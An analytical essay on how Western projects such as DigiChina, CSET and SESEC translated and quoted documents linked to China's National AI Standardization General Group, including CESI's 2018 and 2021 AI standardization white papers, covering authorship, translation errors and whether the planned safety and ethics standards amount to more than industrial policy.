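# How Western analysts have translated and read the documents of China's National AI Standardization General Group

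## What is the General Group, and which of its documents can be read in English?

The National AI Standardization General Group (国家人工智能标准化总体组) coordinates China's technical standards for artificial intelligence. A technical standard is a written specification that many organisations agree to follow, such as the definition of a term or a method for measuring the accuracy of a speech recogniser. Several Chinese committees write standards that touch on AI, and the General Group's job is to plan what they should cover and keep their work consistent. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the government agency responsible for national standards, created the group in January 2018.

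Most readers outside China know the group's work second-hand. Since 2018 a few projects in the United States and Europe have translated or summarised papers linked to it, and analysts have cited those papers as evidence of Chinese concern about AI's dangers or of Chinese ambition to lead the AI industry. Knowing who wrote the papers helps in weighing these readings, but the English citations differ on who wrote them.

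### The group and the bodies around it

The fullest English account of the founding is, unfortunately, a poor one. It is an unsigned and clumsy translation of a report from the Chinese newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*, which a blog reposted as *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* (2019). According to this account, SAC set up the group on 18 January 2018. Zhao Bo became its head. Zhao was dean of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The candidates for deputy head came from Alibaba Cloud, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere, and a separate panel under Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, would advise the group. ("Overall Group", "General Group" and "General Working Group"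 all translate the same Chinese name.)

According to the newspaper, the group's duties were to draw up plans and policies for AI standardization and to coordinate the technical content of national standards. Later descriptions match, including one by Betty Xu, the standards expert whom European institutions post to China. In *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023*, Xu (2023) lists the group's tasks as drafting the standardization roadmap, coordination, pilot trials, promotion and work with international bodies. A few months later, in *China AI Policies and Standardizations*, Xu (2024) placed the group among China's organisations "dedicated" to developing AI standards, but the standards Xu counts there all belong to other committees and alliances. This suggests that the General Group plans the work and leaves drafting the standards to other bodies.

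SAC sits above the General Group. In *China's approach to AI standardisation*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu (2024) explains that SAC sets up technical committees, publishes national standards and represents China at the international standards organisations. CESI belongs to MIIT, not SAC, yet Zhu finds that it houses the secretariats of both main committees that write AI standards, and concludes that the actual work centres on CESI. CESI's dean also headed the General Group, so the two were closely linked from the start.

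The committee closest to the General Group is SAC/TC28/SC42, a subcommittee of SAC's technical committee on information technology. It mirrors SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. SAC created it in March 2020, two years after the General Group, and it first met that August, according to SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021). SESEC adds that the meeting set up "a general working group", which readers could easily mistake for the General Group. By February 2024 the subcommittee had 488 member organisations, 14 working groups, five published national standards and 11 more in development, by Xu's count. The two bodies share people. Wu Wenjun, deputy leader of the General Group, took part in the subcommittee's meeting in Xi'an in December 2023, according to SESEC's *Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 for AI*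 (2024). The subcommittee's meetings in December 2025 drew more than 400 people, and CESI officials presented its priorities for 2026, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026).

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is separate from the General Group and writes the standards on AI security and safety. Most of the recent Chinese documents that foreign safety researchers discuss come from TC260. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reported one example in May 2026, a set of ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications.

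In December 2024 MIIT announced its own AI standards committee to write standards for industry. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) reported the announcement in English. SESEC says the committee, MIIT/TC01, has moved quickly and wants to lead, but notes that China already has SAC's subcommittee for AI standards.

### How Chinese standards work

Chinese standards come in several tiers. SAC publishes national standards, ministries such as MIIT issue industry standards for their own sectors, and associations issue group standards, which English sources also call association standards. National standards are either mandatory (coded GB) or voluntary (coded GB/T, where T stands for "recommended"), while industry and group standards are voluntary. The new national AI projects that Xu listed for 2023 were all GB/T. Xu also describes SAC/TC28/SC42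 first trying out specifications as association standards, with pilot trials, in the hope of better national standards later.

Voluntary standards can still constrain companies. Zhu notes that a law or regulation can make a standard compulsory by adopting it. New America's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, an essay that accompanied the first English excerpts from these papers, points out that officials can audit companies even against a standard that isn't formally binding. For example, Xu explains that TC260 wrote its security requirements for generative AI to support a filing duty in China's 2023 rules on generative AI services.

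White papers and guidelines fall outside these tiers. A white paper surveys a field and recommends what to standardize, and the guidelines discussed below are government plans that list which standards to write. A company cannot comply with either as it would with a standard. Every document in the table below is a planning document of this kind.

### Who puts them into English

DigiChina is a project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. It began at New America, a Washington think tank, and is now part of Stanford University. Its Stanford site hosts the same 2018 essay. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translated for DigiChina, also writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI.

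The largest supplier of English translations is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. A contractor, Etcetera Language Group, translates the documents, and Ben Murphy of CSET edits them. CSET also translates documents on subjects other than standards, such as a government draft on ethics reviews, which Digital Watch covers in *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*.

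SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is Xu's project. The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the three European standards organisations fund it, and its stated tasks include informing Europeans, gathering intelligence and "technical lobbying". It mostly writes summaries, but it also circulates English material from the Chinese side, such as a version of CESI's July 2025 work report (SESEC, 2025).

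Concordia AI writes about Chinese AI safety and governance for foreign readers, but it is based in Beijing, so it isn't quite an outside observer in the way the others are. Still, the few analysts in this field sometimes work together. Concordia AI organised the English version of a scholars' draft AI law, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Murphy contributed to it, and DigiChina published it.

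### What exists, and how late it came

Two white papers and two sets of guidelines make up the core of the English collection. CESI published the most quoted of them, the AI Standardization White Paper, in January 2018 (CESI, 2018), and a new edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, three years later (CESI, 2021). Between the two, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and four other government bodies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), a plan for the whole system of AI standards. The successor to these guidelines exists in English both as a draft for public comment, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), and as the final text from MIIT and three other bodies.

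| Document | Issuer | Chinese text online | Translator | English date | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 white paper | CESI | 24 January 2018 | Jeffrey Ding, for DigiChina | 20 June 2018 | Partial: sections 3.3 and 3.4 | 5 months |
| 2018 white paper | CESI | 24 January 2018 | CSET | No date shown; by 29 September 2021 | Full | At most 3 years 8 months |
| 2020 guidelines | SAC, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT | 9 August 2020 | CSET | 15 November 2021 | Full | 15 months |
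| 2021 white paper | CESI | 21 July 2021 | CSET | 29 September 2021 | Full | 10 weeks |
| 2024 guidelines, draft | A department of MIIT | 18 January 2024 | CSET | 12 June 2024 | Full | 5 months |
| 2024 guidelines, final | MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, SAC | 2 July 2024 | CSET | 1 October 2025 | Full | 15 months |

CSET's translation of the 2018 white paper is undated, but it existed by 29 September 2021, when CSET finished translating the 2021 edition and referred readers to the earlier translation in a footnote. So for some time after June 2018, possibly years, English readers who wanted more than a news summary had only Ding's excerpts. These cover safety, ethics and privacy and the case for standardization, and they amount to roughly four pages of a text whose table of contents runs to page 54.

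The guidelines were slow to appear in English in both rounds, and the 2024 delay was more awkward. MIIT took comments on the draft from 17 to 31 January. CSET's English version of the draft is dated 12 June, more than four months after the comment period closed and a week after the date on the final text. From then until October 2025, readers who relied on CSET were using a superseded draft with six branches of standards instead of the final text's seven.

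English summaries of these documents appeared before full translations that an analyst could quote and check. Synced (2018), an AI news site, described the 2018 white paper in English one day after CESI posted it. SESEC's 2021 report summarised the 2020 guidelines, including their stages and all eight branches, about three months before CSET published the full text in English.

### Whose documents are they?

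Chinese official papers often name on the cover a "compiling unit" (编写单位), which wrote the text, and a "guidance unit" (指导单位), which oversaw it. For the 2018 white paper, CSET lists CESI as the compiling unit and SAC's 2nd Industrial Department as the guidance unit. The General Group has neither role, so the white paper is not formally its own, although it is the paper outsiders most readily connect with the group.

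English-language readers have credited the white paper to different bodies. In June 2018, DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* presented it as SAC's white paper, a joint effort by more than 30 organisations that CESI oversaw. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, credits CESI, as do Zhu and the law firm Covington & Burling in *China's Framework of AI Standards Moves Ahead*. The difference matters because a paper by SAC would carry the authority of the state's standards agency, whereas CESI is a research institute. In the preface, CESI describes the paper as sharing research results and offering "only a moderate amount of opinion-based statements".

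The white paper is linked to the General Group partly by timing, since CESI posted it six days after SAC founded the group, but more strongly by Zhao Bo, who ran both CESI and the group. In the newspaper report on the founding, Zhao calls standardization "the commanding height of industrial competition"; the white paper's preface has "the commanding heights of industry competition" in an otherwise almost identical sentence. The two translators were probably translating the same Chinese sentence. It seems fair to read the 2018 paper as a guide to what the group's leadership thought that month, as long as it isn't cited as a General Group publication.

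The 2021 edition is more firmly linked to the General Group, which CSET's front matter lists as a guidance unit alongside SAC/TC28/SC42, with CESI again as compiling unit. More than fifty institutions contributed, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and IBM. CESI writes in the edition that it leads the work on the AI standards system and relies on the General Group to bring companies, universities and users together in support. The group may have played the same part in the government guidelines, but the 2020 text, signed by five government bodies, never mentions it.

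CSET also translated TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), which adds to the confusion because its English title differs from that of the CESI white papers only by the word "Security". CESI posted the Chinese original on its own website.

Outside accounts tie the remaining two papers, both on ethics, more directly to the group. The timeline in MERICS (2021) credits the General Group with a 2019 *AI Ethical Risks Analysis Report*. Other accounts attribute 2023 guidelines on standardizing AI ethics governance to the group; Xu lists what is probably the same document as a published white paper under SAC/TC28/SC42. No English translation of either paper turned up.

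## How did translation and quotation change what the documents said?

The translators made few serious errors in the passages compared below. The larger distortions came from how people chose which pages to translate and how others quoted the translations. The word *anquan* is a partial exception, since no single English word covers its full meaning.

### Which pages reached English readers

DigiChina's excerpt contains sections 3.3 and 3.4 of CESI's 2018 white paper. DigiChina was open about being selective, describing them in its introduction as "some of the most interesting parts" of the paper. The table of contents in CSET's full translation lists the sections around them.

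| Part of the 2018 white paper | Starts on page | Approximate length | In DigiChina's excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preface | 1 | 2 pages | No |
| 2. Outline of AI | 3 | 7 pages | No |
| 3.1 Key technologies | 10 | 11 pages | No |
| 3.2 The AI industry | 21 | 9 pages | No |
| 3.3 Safety, ethics and privacy | 30 | 3 pages | Yes |
| 3.4 The role of standardization | 33 | 1 page | Yes |
| 4. Current state of standardization | 34 | 9 pages | No |
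| 5. The planned system of standards | 43 | 11 pages | No |
| 6. Recommendations | 54 | 1 page or more | No |

The two sections run from page 32 to page 36 of the Chinese original, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书* (2018), which has a 60-page main text and 38 pages of annexes. So DigiChina's readers got roughly a twelfth of the main text. Most of the rest describes technologies, products and existing standards. Biometric identification takes nearly two pages, while the subsection on AI safety takes about one.

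Someone who read only the excerpt could easily take the white paper for an essay on AI ethics that also argues for standards. New America's companion essay, which Jeffrey Ding wrote with Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, slightly encouraged that reading with the heading "Data privacy, AI ethics a focus of white paper". But the three had clearly read well beyond what DigiChina published, since they describe the planned system of standards, reproduce its diagram in English and mention the annex of 200 standards.

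They also report that CESI lists 23 standards as urgently needed, but the Chinese table has 31. Number 23, a guide to assessing smart speakers, is the last row on its page, and the other eight are on the next page, so whoever counted probably stopped at the page break. The omission matters because those eight include the only entry that CESI filed under *anquan*.

Synced's early summary listed all ten company case studies in the annex, from Alibaba's traffic system to Haier's factories, while DigiChina translated none of them. (Synced also described the annex of 200 standards as a list of 200 technologies.) Neither selection was dishonest, but an analyst arguing that the white paper was mainly about ethics, or mainly about industry, could have found an English text to support either claim.

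### The "technology dominance" quotation

One misquotation spread more widely than the others. The misquoted sentence, in section 3.4, is about the United States, the EU and Japan. CESI names an American research plan, the EU's Human Brain Project and a Japanese programme. In Ding's translation, all three contain proposals on core technologies, talent and standards, "trying to seize a new round of science and technology initiative".

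The companion essay applies the phrase to China rather than to other governments. Ding, Triolo and Sacks first note that these governments have policies on AI standards, then write that the white paper presents standardization as crucial to "seizing a new round of technology dominance" and to making Chinese products competitive. A year later, Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules* left out the other governments and cited the white paper as evidence that China sees setting the world's AI standards as a way of "seizing a new round of technology dominance". Axios credited Ding with the translation, but the published excerpt doesn't contain the word "dominance" or describe China as the one seizing anything.

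"Dominance" is arguably closer than "initiative" to the Chinese term 主导权, which means the power to lead or dominate, so that change isn't the problem. The essay may be quoting an earlier draft of the translation, since its quotation about consent to data use also differs slightly from the published excerpt, with no real change of meaning.

The essay misattributes the quotation, because CESI never uses the phrase about China. The term 主导权 occurs twice in the Chinese text, in section 3.4 and in the preface, where CSET's translation has the world's developed nations "striving for dominance in a new round of international competition". CESI doesn't count China among those nations, since it writes in section 3.4 that China's overall level of AI development still lags behind theirs.

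The essay can be read sympathetically, because CESI describes its rivals' plans just before China's own and then urges more attention to standards, which implies that China should compete for the same prize. CESI's stated aims are also ambitious. In the preface it argues that if China moves fast, it is "entirely possible to seize the commanding heights of standards innovation". In its closing recommendations it calls standardization an important means for China's AI industry to move first and gain an advantage in global competition. It also wants China to have more 话语权, or "right to speak", in international standards work.

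So Axios' readers got a roughly correct idea of Chinese ambition but false evidence for it. They also missed CESI's argument that other governments had already started and China was behind, which is more defensive than the quotation suggests. Leading in standards, or giving an industry an edge, is also a narrower goal than dominating technology.

Analysts writing after 2021 needed the phrase less. The preface to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) quotes Xi Jinping calling AI development an important way for China to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". The quotation explicitly refers to China, but Xi is talking about AI as a whole, not about standards.

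CESI uses the same sentence, word for word, in the preface and section 3.4, so the two English versions can be compared directly. In Ding's translation, standardization is "a key point in industrial competition", while in CSET's it is "the commanding heights of industry competition". CSET's is closer, because 制高点 means high ground that commands the surrounding terrain. Ding's excerpt has two softened phrases in one short section, this one and "initiative", but one of them is about foreign governments, so it's hard to see a slant in China's favour.

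CSET's version of the preface also translates the same Chinese verb and noun in two ways. Big technology companies want to "seize the high ground" in AI, while China might "seize the commanding heights" of standards innovation. CESI also applies the noun, 制高点, to voice interfaces and AI chips, which suggests that it has mostly lost its military connotation. Analysts who infer much from "commanding heights" are relying on a stock phrase.

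### Two principles or four

Ding, Triolo and Sacks say the white paper has "four key principles" of AI ethics: human interests, liability, transparency, and the "consistency of rights and responsibilities". Ding's own excerpt has two. The first, human interests, is that AI should ultimately benefit people. The second, liability, is that it should be clear who answers for the technology and who compensates those it harms. Liability includes the other two, transparency in developing AI and consistency of rights and responsibilities in applying it. The Chinese text has the same structure, with only two numbered principles.

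Flattening the list into four equal principles makes transparency look like a value in its own right. CESI's reasoning is more practical. It says people should know how and why a system made a decision, partly to predict how the system will develop and partly because this is crucial for assigning liability.

The English wording may have contributed to the mistake. The Chinese word 责任 covers both "liability" and "responsibility". Ding used "liability" for the main principle and "responsibilities" for the one beneath it, which hides the connection between them. He also translated the lower principle in two ways within a few lines, first as "equal rights and responsibility" and then as "consistency of rights and responsibilities", so a careful reader might even count five principles. Still, the essay fairly describes the lower principle as meaning that companies accept some scrutiny of their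 algorithms and keep the right to protect trade secrets. The miscount is a small error that readers can correct from the excerpt.

### Safety or security?

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) from security (protection from attackers). *Anquan* (安全) covers both, and Chinese writers add another word when they need to separate them. For example, a list of AI topics that CESI reproduces from the international committee above SC 42 has separate entries for 社会安全 (roughly, the *anquan* of society) and 生产安全 (the *anquan* of production), which probably translate plain "security" and "safety" in the English original.

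Both translations of the 2018 white paper use "safety" in the heading of section 3.3.1, but they differ in how they translate 安全/伦理, the category of planned standards that cuts across all the others. New America's essay calls it safety and ethics, and notes that the first word is "also translated as 'security'". CSET calls it "Security/ethics standards". The Chinese text uses 安全 in both the section heading and the category name, but CSET's table of contents makes CESI seem to discuss AI safety in chapter 3 and plan standards for something different in chapter 5.

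Either choice is reasonable, because CESI puts the *anquan* of robots and driverless cars in this category along with data security and privacy. But the choice can change the meaning of a sentence. CESI says of this category that there are still rather few standards on 人工智能自身安全, the *anquan* of AI itself. Translated as "safety", this is an admission that China had few standards for keeping AI systems from doing harm, while "security" could just as well refer to protecting AI systems from hackers. Which one CESI meant isn't clear from the surrounding text.

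In his excerpt, Ding translates the Chinese word *anquan* as both "security" and "safety" within a single paragraph. He writes that people need to trust that AI's "security benefits" are much greater than its harms, and two sentences later he begins with "In order to ensure safety". "Security benefits" may make a Western reader think of policing, but the paragraph is about whether people trust the AI tools they use, so "safety" would have been better.

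Context sometimes shows whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". Two of the eight urgent standards that the essay's count missed have *anquan* in their titles. One is a test method for virtual-reality headsets, where only "safety" makes sense. The other, the only entry in the *anquan* category, concerns 安全态势感知, a standard cybersecurity term usually translated as "security situational awareness".

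English can also blur Chinese distinctions. In CSET's translation of the preface, AI already has applications in the "financial, security, and service industries". "Security" there translates 安防 (the business of cameras, alarms and guards), not *anquan*. The number of times "security" appears in a translation is therefore a poor measure of how much CESI cared about *anquan*. Similarly, a search for "safety" in CSET's titles will miss TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019).

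### Introductory notes and database labels

CSET puts a short note at the top of each translation's web page, and busy readers may read little else. The note on the 2018 white paper describes a "government-issued" document with examples of AI applications by "China's leading tech companies". The note on the 2021 edition describes a paper from a "state-run think tank", with case studies "in fields such as mass surveillance and smart logistics". A reader who compared the notes might conclude that the 2021 edition was less official than the 2018 one and more focused on surveillance.

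Neither conclusion is correct, because CESI compiled both editions and the first one already contained a surveillance case. In that case, the Chongqing company Kaize describes a face-recognition system for the police. Officers in a Chongqing shopping district put fugitives, drug users and people with records of theft on a watch list, and the system compared the faces of everyone active in the district against it. "Mass surveillance" seems a fair description of this, but CSET's editors used the phrase only for the later edition.

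Synced, by contrast, gave the same case a milder label than the Chinese title did. It called the system "crowd identification in public security", which a reader could take to mean software for counting crowds. CESI's title has 重点人群, which in this setting means people of particular interest to the police.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, carries CSET's translation of the 2020 guidelines and adds its own description. It lists them as the Chinese government's *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020), with the status "Proposed" and a warning that the government has not yet enacted them.

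This is wrong. The official notice is dated 27 July 2020, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu reprinted it in full in *五部门印发《国家新一代人工智能标准体系建设指南》* (2020). In it, five departments issue the guidelines to provincial authorities and national standards committees, with instructions to carry them out conscientiously. CESI also writes of implementing the guidelines in the preface to its 2021 white paper.

CSET prints "Draft for Feedback" under the title when a document is a draft, as it did for MIIT's guidelines of January 2024. Its translation of the 2020 guidelines from the Standardization Administration of China has no such label, so the translation did not cause the error. By the time AGORA collected the text in October 2024, the government had already issued the guidelines' successor. One possible cause is that AGORA's categories suit bills, which a legislature proposes and then enacts, better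 than Chinese administrative plans. "Issued" would be accurate, while "enacted" could also mislead if readers took it to mean binding law.

AGORA also supplies a machine-generated summary, which it marks as awaiting review. According to the summary, the guidelines prioritize "international cooperation, security, and ethical considerations by 2023". The full translation, further down the same page, correctly gives the 2023 goal as an initial system of standards focused on data, algorithms, systems and services, starting in industries such as manufacturing, transport and finance. Ethics appears in the goal for 2021, as one of the subjects of more than 20 standards due for preliminary research.

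## Are the ethics and safety standards substantive, or mainly industrial policy?

The standards CESI planned and listed reflect industrial policy more than concern about safety, but the safety work has some substance. CESI's two white papers list dozens of real security standards, though most deal with ordinary cybersecurity. CESI listed no ethics standards in 2018 and only one, unfinished, in 2021.

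### The industrial-policy reading

New America's companion essay of June 2018 makes the early case that the standards are mainly industrial policy, starting with patents. Some standards, such as those for 5G, can't be followed without using a patented invention. A company that gets its invention into such a standard collects royalties from everyone else who builds compliant equipment.

This argument fits some AI standards much better than others. At an international meeting in April 2018, Chinese delegates proposed work on representing and compressing neural networks, where a company could well own the best method. But it's hard to see who would collect royalties on a standard for ethical design.

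Competitiveness is a broader motive. Ding, Triolo and Sacks point to China's 2017 AI development plan, which aimed for the country to have one of the world's leading AI industries and initial technical standards by 2020. They also use the misattributed quotation about "technology dominance" here, but this part of their case doesn't depend on it. They say the phrase "right to speak" reflects a grievance that Chinese representatives had little part in writing the rules of the global internet, and that the government didn't want this to happen again with AI.

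The essay lists 30 organisations that contributed to the white paper, and 21 of them are companies, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and SenseTime. Three are subsidiaries of the foreign companies IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Ding, Triolo and Sacks note that major civil society groups were absent, and contrast this with American bodies such as the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI. The contrast is a little generous to the United States, since technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. CESI's list of contributors to the 2021 edition of the white paper also includes no civil society groups.

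Companies do much of the work on technical standards in other countries too, so the list of drafters is fairly weak evidence. The General Group's job description is better evidence. CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), the Chinese text of the white paper, describes the group's task, without mentioning safety or ethics, as building a system of standards centered on key technologies and directed toward industry applications.

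### Trust, audits and privacy

Ding, Triolo and Sacks don't think money is the only motive. They argue that if a face-recognition system or a service robot fails badly in public, people may turn against the technology, and that good testing standards make such failures less likely. CESI similarly treats public trust as a condition for developing AI at all in the excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

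The essay's point about audits is another good reason to take Chinese standards seriously. But its examples come mainly from cybersecurity and the digital economy, so they don't show that anyone audits companies against the AI ethics standards CESI was proposing.

CESI is frankest about privacy in the 2018 white paper. It warns that AI can infer what people chose not to disclose, sometimes from data about somebody else. For example, one person's online behaviour may reveal something about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to share anything. CESI concludes that consent alone is not enough protection, and it wants rules on what AI may be used to infer as well as on what companies collect. It also suggests "algorithmic agents", software that would grant or refuse access to data on a person's behalf.

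Notably for a state think tank, CESI extends the warning to the state. Its paper observes that AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use citizens' data, and calls for attention to "improper use of personal data by government departments and government workers".

But CESI objects to misuse of the data, not to its collection. In the preface, CESI looks forward to AI that can "promptly grasp changes in collective consciousness and psychology" and so improve how officials govern society. The annex presents the Chongqing police watch list as a successful application.

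Ding, Triolo and Sacks see in these passages a real and unresolved argument between a public that wants limits on data collection and a government that doesn't want those limits to slow AI down. That seems right, but judging by titles, nothing in CESI's 2018 or 2021 list of standards restricts what officials may do with personal data. The nearest entry, from 2018, is about opening and sharing government data.

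### What the lists contain

Each white paper has an annex listing AI-related standards and their status. These lists are a better test than the prose because they show which topics the standards work focused on. The table gives the number of entries in each annex.

| | 2018 list | 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 200 | 215 |
| Issued | 81 | 162 |
| In development or under review | 88 | 43 |
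| Planned | 31 | 10 |
| Entries under security or ethics | 10 (5%) | 33 (15%) |
| Of these, issued | 2 | 24 |
| Of these, in development | 7 | 8 |
| Of these, planned | 1 | 1 |
| Of these, on ethics | 0 | 1 |

Issued standards in the safety category rose from 2 to 24, but some of this apparently rapid catch-up only reflects a change in what CESI counted. Nine of the 24 date from 2016 or 2017, before the first white paper came out. In 2018, CESI left eight of them off its list and filed the ninth under smart terminals.

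The other 15 are newer. At least two of them, a security model for the Internet of Things and a protocol for checking identity with biometrics, were on the 2018 list as work in progress, so some of the planned security work was finished.

Most of the 24 standards have little to do with AI. They cover radio-frequency tags, smart-card readers, mobile phones and firewalls for industrial control systems. The four on biometrics come closest to AI, and none of the 24 has "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in its title. A firewall standard can be substantive without being evidence of concern about AI.

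Two entries in the category name AI in their titles, and neither was finished. A standard on privacy-preserving machine learning was still to be developed. A model for assessing AI risk, the only entry CESI filed under ethics, was under study. The model is more concrete than a list of principles. CESI's outline divides AI risk into technology, management and application risks, with items beneath them that include bias, controllability, the right to know, and independent monitoring and auditing. But the project was for a voluntary association standard.

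Finished standards written specifically for AI were scarce in general, not only in ethics. Apart from four old vocabularies, the 2021 list has 13 issued standards with "artificial intelligence" in their titles, all of them association standards. They cover subjects such as chips, data labelling and machine translation, and CESI filed none of them under security and ethics. (A separate table in the white paper includes an issued association standard on visual privacy that the annex omits.) The associations' first AI standards were mostly about performance and compatibility.

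Counting by category also misses some standards on physical safety, as opposed to security, because CESI filed several of them under products. The 2018 list has seven more entries with *anquan* in their titles outside the security category, including safety requirements for industrial and educational robots. In the 2021 list, CESI put the safety of weeding robots under agriculture and the safety of personal assistant robots under products.

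Not all seven belong in a list of AI standards, though. One is a safety standard for forklifts and similar vehicles, and its title excludes driverless ones.

### What happened to the urgent standards

The 31 planned standards in the 2018 list are the same 31 that CESI called urgent. Only two, on situational awareness and virtual-reality headsets, have *anquan* in their titles, and none is about ethics.

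By 2021 several of the urgent industrial standards had moved forward. The first part of a series on voice interaction became a national standard in 2020. Diagnosis systems for medical images got an association standard the same year, and standards on AI terminology and neural network compression were under study. Neither of the two *anquan* standards appears in the 2021 list under a recognisable title. CESI may have merged them into other projects, but the urgent safety standards appear not to have gone ahead.

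CESI's recommendations changed in the same direction. The last of its five recommendations in 2018 was to improve standards, laws and policies on safety, ethics and privacy. None of the five in the 2021 edition is about safety or ethics. One is about de facto standards, which are specifications that become standard through wide use rather than official approval. CESI calls these the "assassin's mace" of industrial competition, a Chinese expression for a decisive weapon.

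CESI's plans still included some safety work. Two of the ten standards that it singled out for early work in 2021 were the risk assessment model and the privacy standard for machine learning. The other eight included standards for computing resources, server performance and adapting AI software to different chips.

CESI counts 31 standards, finished or in progress, from SC 42, the international committee. Ten belong to the working group on trustworthiness and cover subjects including bias, explainability, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. SC 42 has a narrower remit than CESI's list, so the percentages aren't comparable, but it had clearly gone further in turning these concerns into separate standards. It was not far ahead in finished work, since only two of the ten had been published by then.

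### Targets in the government guidelines

Ethics is more prominent in the official guidelines' aims than in their targets. The Standardization Administration of China and four other bodies open the 2020 guidelines by giving ethical, security and privacy standards a leading role, alongside basic general-purpose standards. In the target for 2021, ethics is only one of the subjects for preliminary research. CESI's July 2021 list, which has one ethics standard under study, is about what that target would lead one to expect.

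The Chinese government (2024) set more numerical targets in the successor guidelines. By 2026 it wanted more than 50 new national and industry standards, efforts to promote and apply standards at more than 1,000 companies, and Chinese participation in more than 20 international standards.

None of these targets is specific to safety or ethics. Officials could meet all three with standards for chips and factory software, so meeting them wouldn't show whether safety standards had advanced. This isn't evidence that officials planned to neglect safety.

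### Influence abroad

Ding, Triolo and Sacks were worried about international standards as well as China's domestic ones. They thought that Chinese success in international bodies could shift AI governance towards government-driven technical organisations and weaken the independent groups that take part in the debate in North America and Europe.

Their main evidence was SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. CESI coordinated a large Chinese delegation, which presented the white paper. A CESI official, Liu Yuli, became convener of a study group on computational approaches to AI. SC 42's parent committee also indicated it would ask for a wider remit covering social issues such as algorithmic bias, which would give China's delegates a say on ethics as well as technology.

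The most important post, the secretariat, went to the American National Standards Institute after what people familiar with the process describe as a hard contest. The secretariat guides much of a committee's work. China got a consolation of sorts, according to Ding, Triolo and Sacks, when Beijing was chosen for the meeting and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, was chosen as chair. But a chair who works for a Chinese company doesn't necessarily act for the Chinese government.

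According to the essay, ISO and IEC, the parent bodies of SC 42, were in the process of adopting 20 of the 200 standards in CESI's annex, which would suggest that China already had a lot of influence. Nineteen of the 20 concern biometrics, and the other concerns robots.

The Chinese table is evidence of the reverse, international influence on China. The column in question gives the number of the international standard that China adopted and marks the Chinese version as "identical" or "modified". For example, a 2010 Chinese standard on exchanging biometric data is a modified version of a 2006 ISO/IEC standard. There are exactly 20 such entries, 19 on biometrics and one on robots, so they must be the ones the essay refers to.

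China clearly wants to lead on AI standards. In 2021 CESI recommended getting more Chinese experts into posts as secretaries and conveners, explicitly to strengthen the country's "right to speak". It also recommended relying partly on the General Group to organise Chinese participation.

The results CESI could report were smaller. It credits China with promoting a new international working group in July 2020 on affective computing (software that recognises or responds to emotions). That group sits under a committee on user interfaces, not SC 42. SC 42 did take up bias and other social concerns, as Ding, Triolo and Sacks expected, but nothing in CESI's account suggests that China steered that work.

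### Can a standard be both?

The two readings are compatible, and Ding, Triolo and Sacks hold both. They conclude that standards in AI policy primarily serve economic development but also other strategic aims. CESI goes further and makes safety part of the economic case. In the 2021 edition, it says that safety and ethics standards support a compliance system that will keep the AI industry's development "healthy and orderly".

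The industrial robot standard in the 2018 list can serve both safety and industrial policy, so asking which of the two is its purpose isn't very useful. It and the forklift standard are the only national standards on the list with the mandatory GB code, and both are about machine safety. China adopted the robot standard from ISO without changes. It protects people who work near robots, and a manufacturer that meets it should also find it easier to sell abroad.

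The harder cases are those where safety would conflict with the industry's interests. One is CESI's 2018 principle on rights and responsibilities, which involves a trade-off between scrutiny and trade secrets. CESI admits that neither business nor government had fully put the principle into practice, and that trade-secret protection and transparency were out of balance. A finished standard on what companies must disclose would be good evidence that ethics could sometimes outweigh the industry's interests, but judging by its titles, the 2021 list doesn't contain one.

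### Is there evidence of compliance?

These documents contain very little. "Issued" in CESI's lists means that a standard exists, not that anyone follows it. Every national standard in the 2021 list is voluntary, including those on security.

CESI's own remarks suggest that checking compliance with AI standards was at an early stage. In 2018 it cited a working platform that tested whether fingerprint products met the relevant standards, and it recommended building similar services for key AI standards. In 2021 it was still recommending that China build a system for assessing compliance, starting with trials in the national AI pilot zones. It also wrote that China did not yet have a system of AI testing standards, and that the tests needed to be fairer and more authoritative.

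The 2024 target of 1,000 companies measures how widely officials promote the standards, so it doesn't show whether companies follow them. A company can attend a training session, or even help write a standard, without changing its products. Better evidence would be test results, audit findings, or products that a company withdrew or changed because they failed to meet a standard. For AI safety, the most likely place to find such evidence is TC260's work on generative AI, where the law requires companies to make filings.

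## What do the documents show about Chinese thinking on AI risk?

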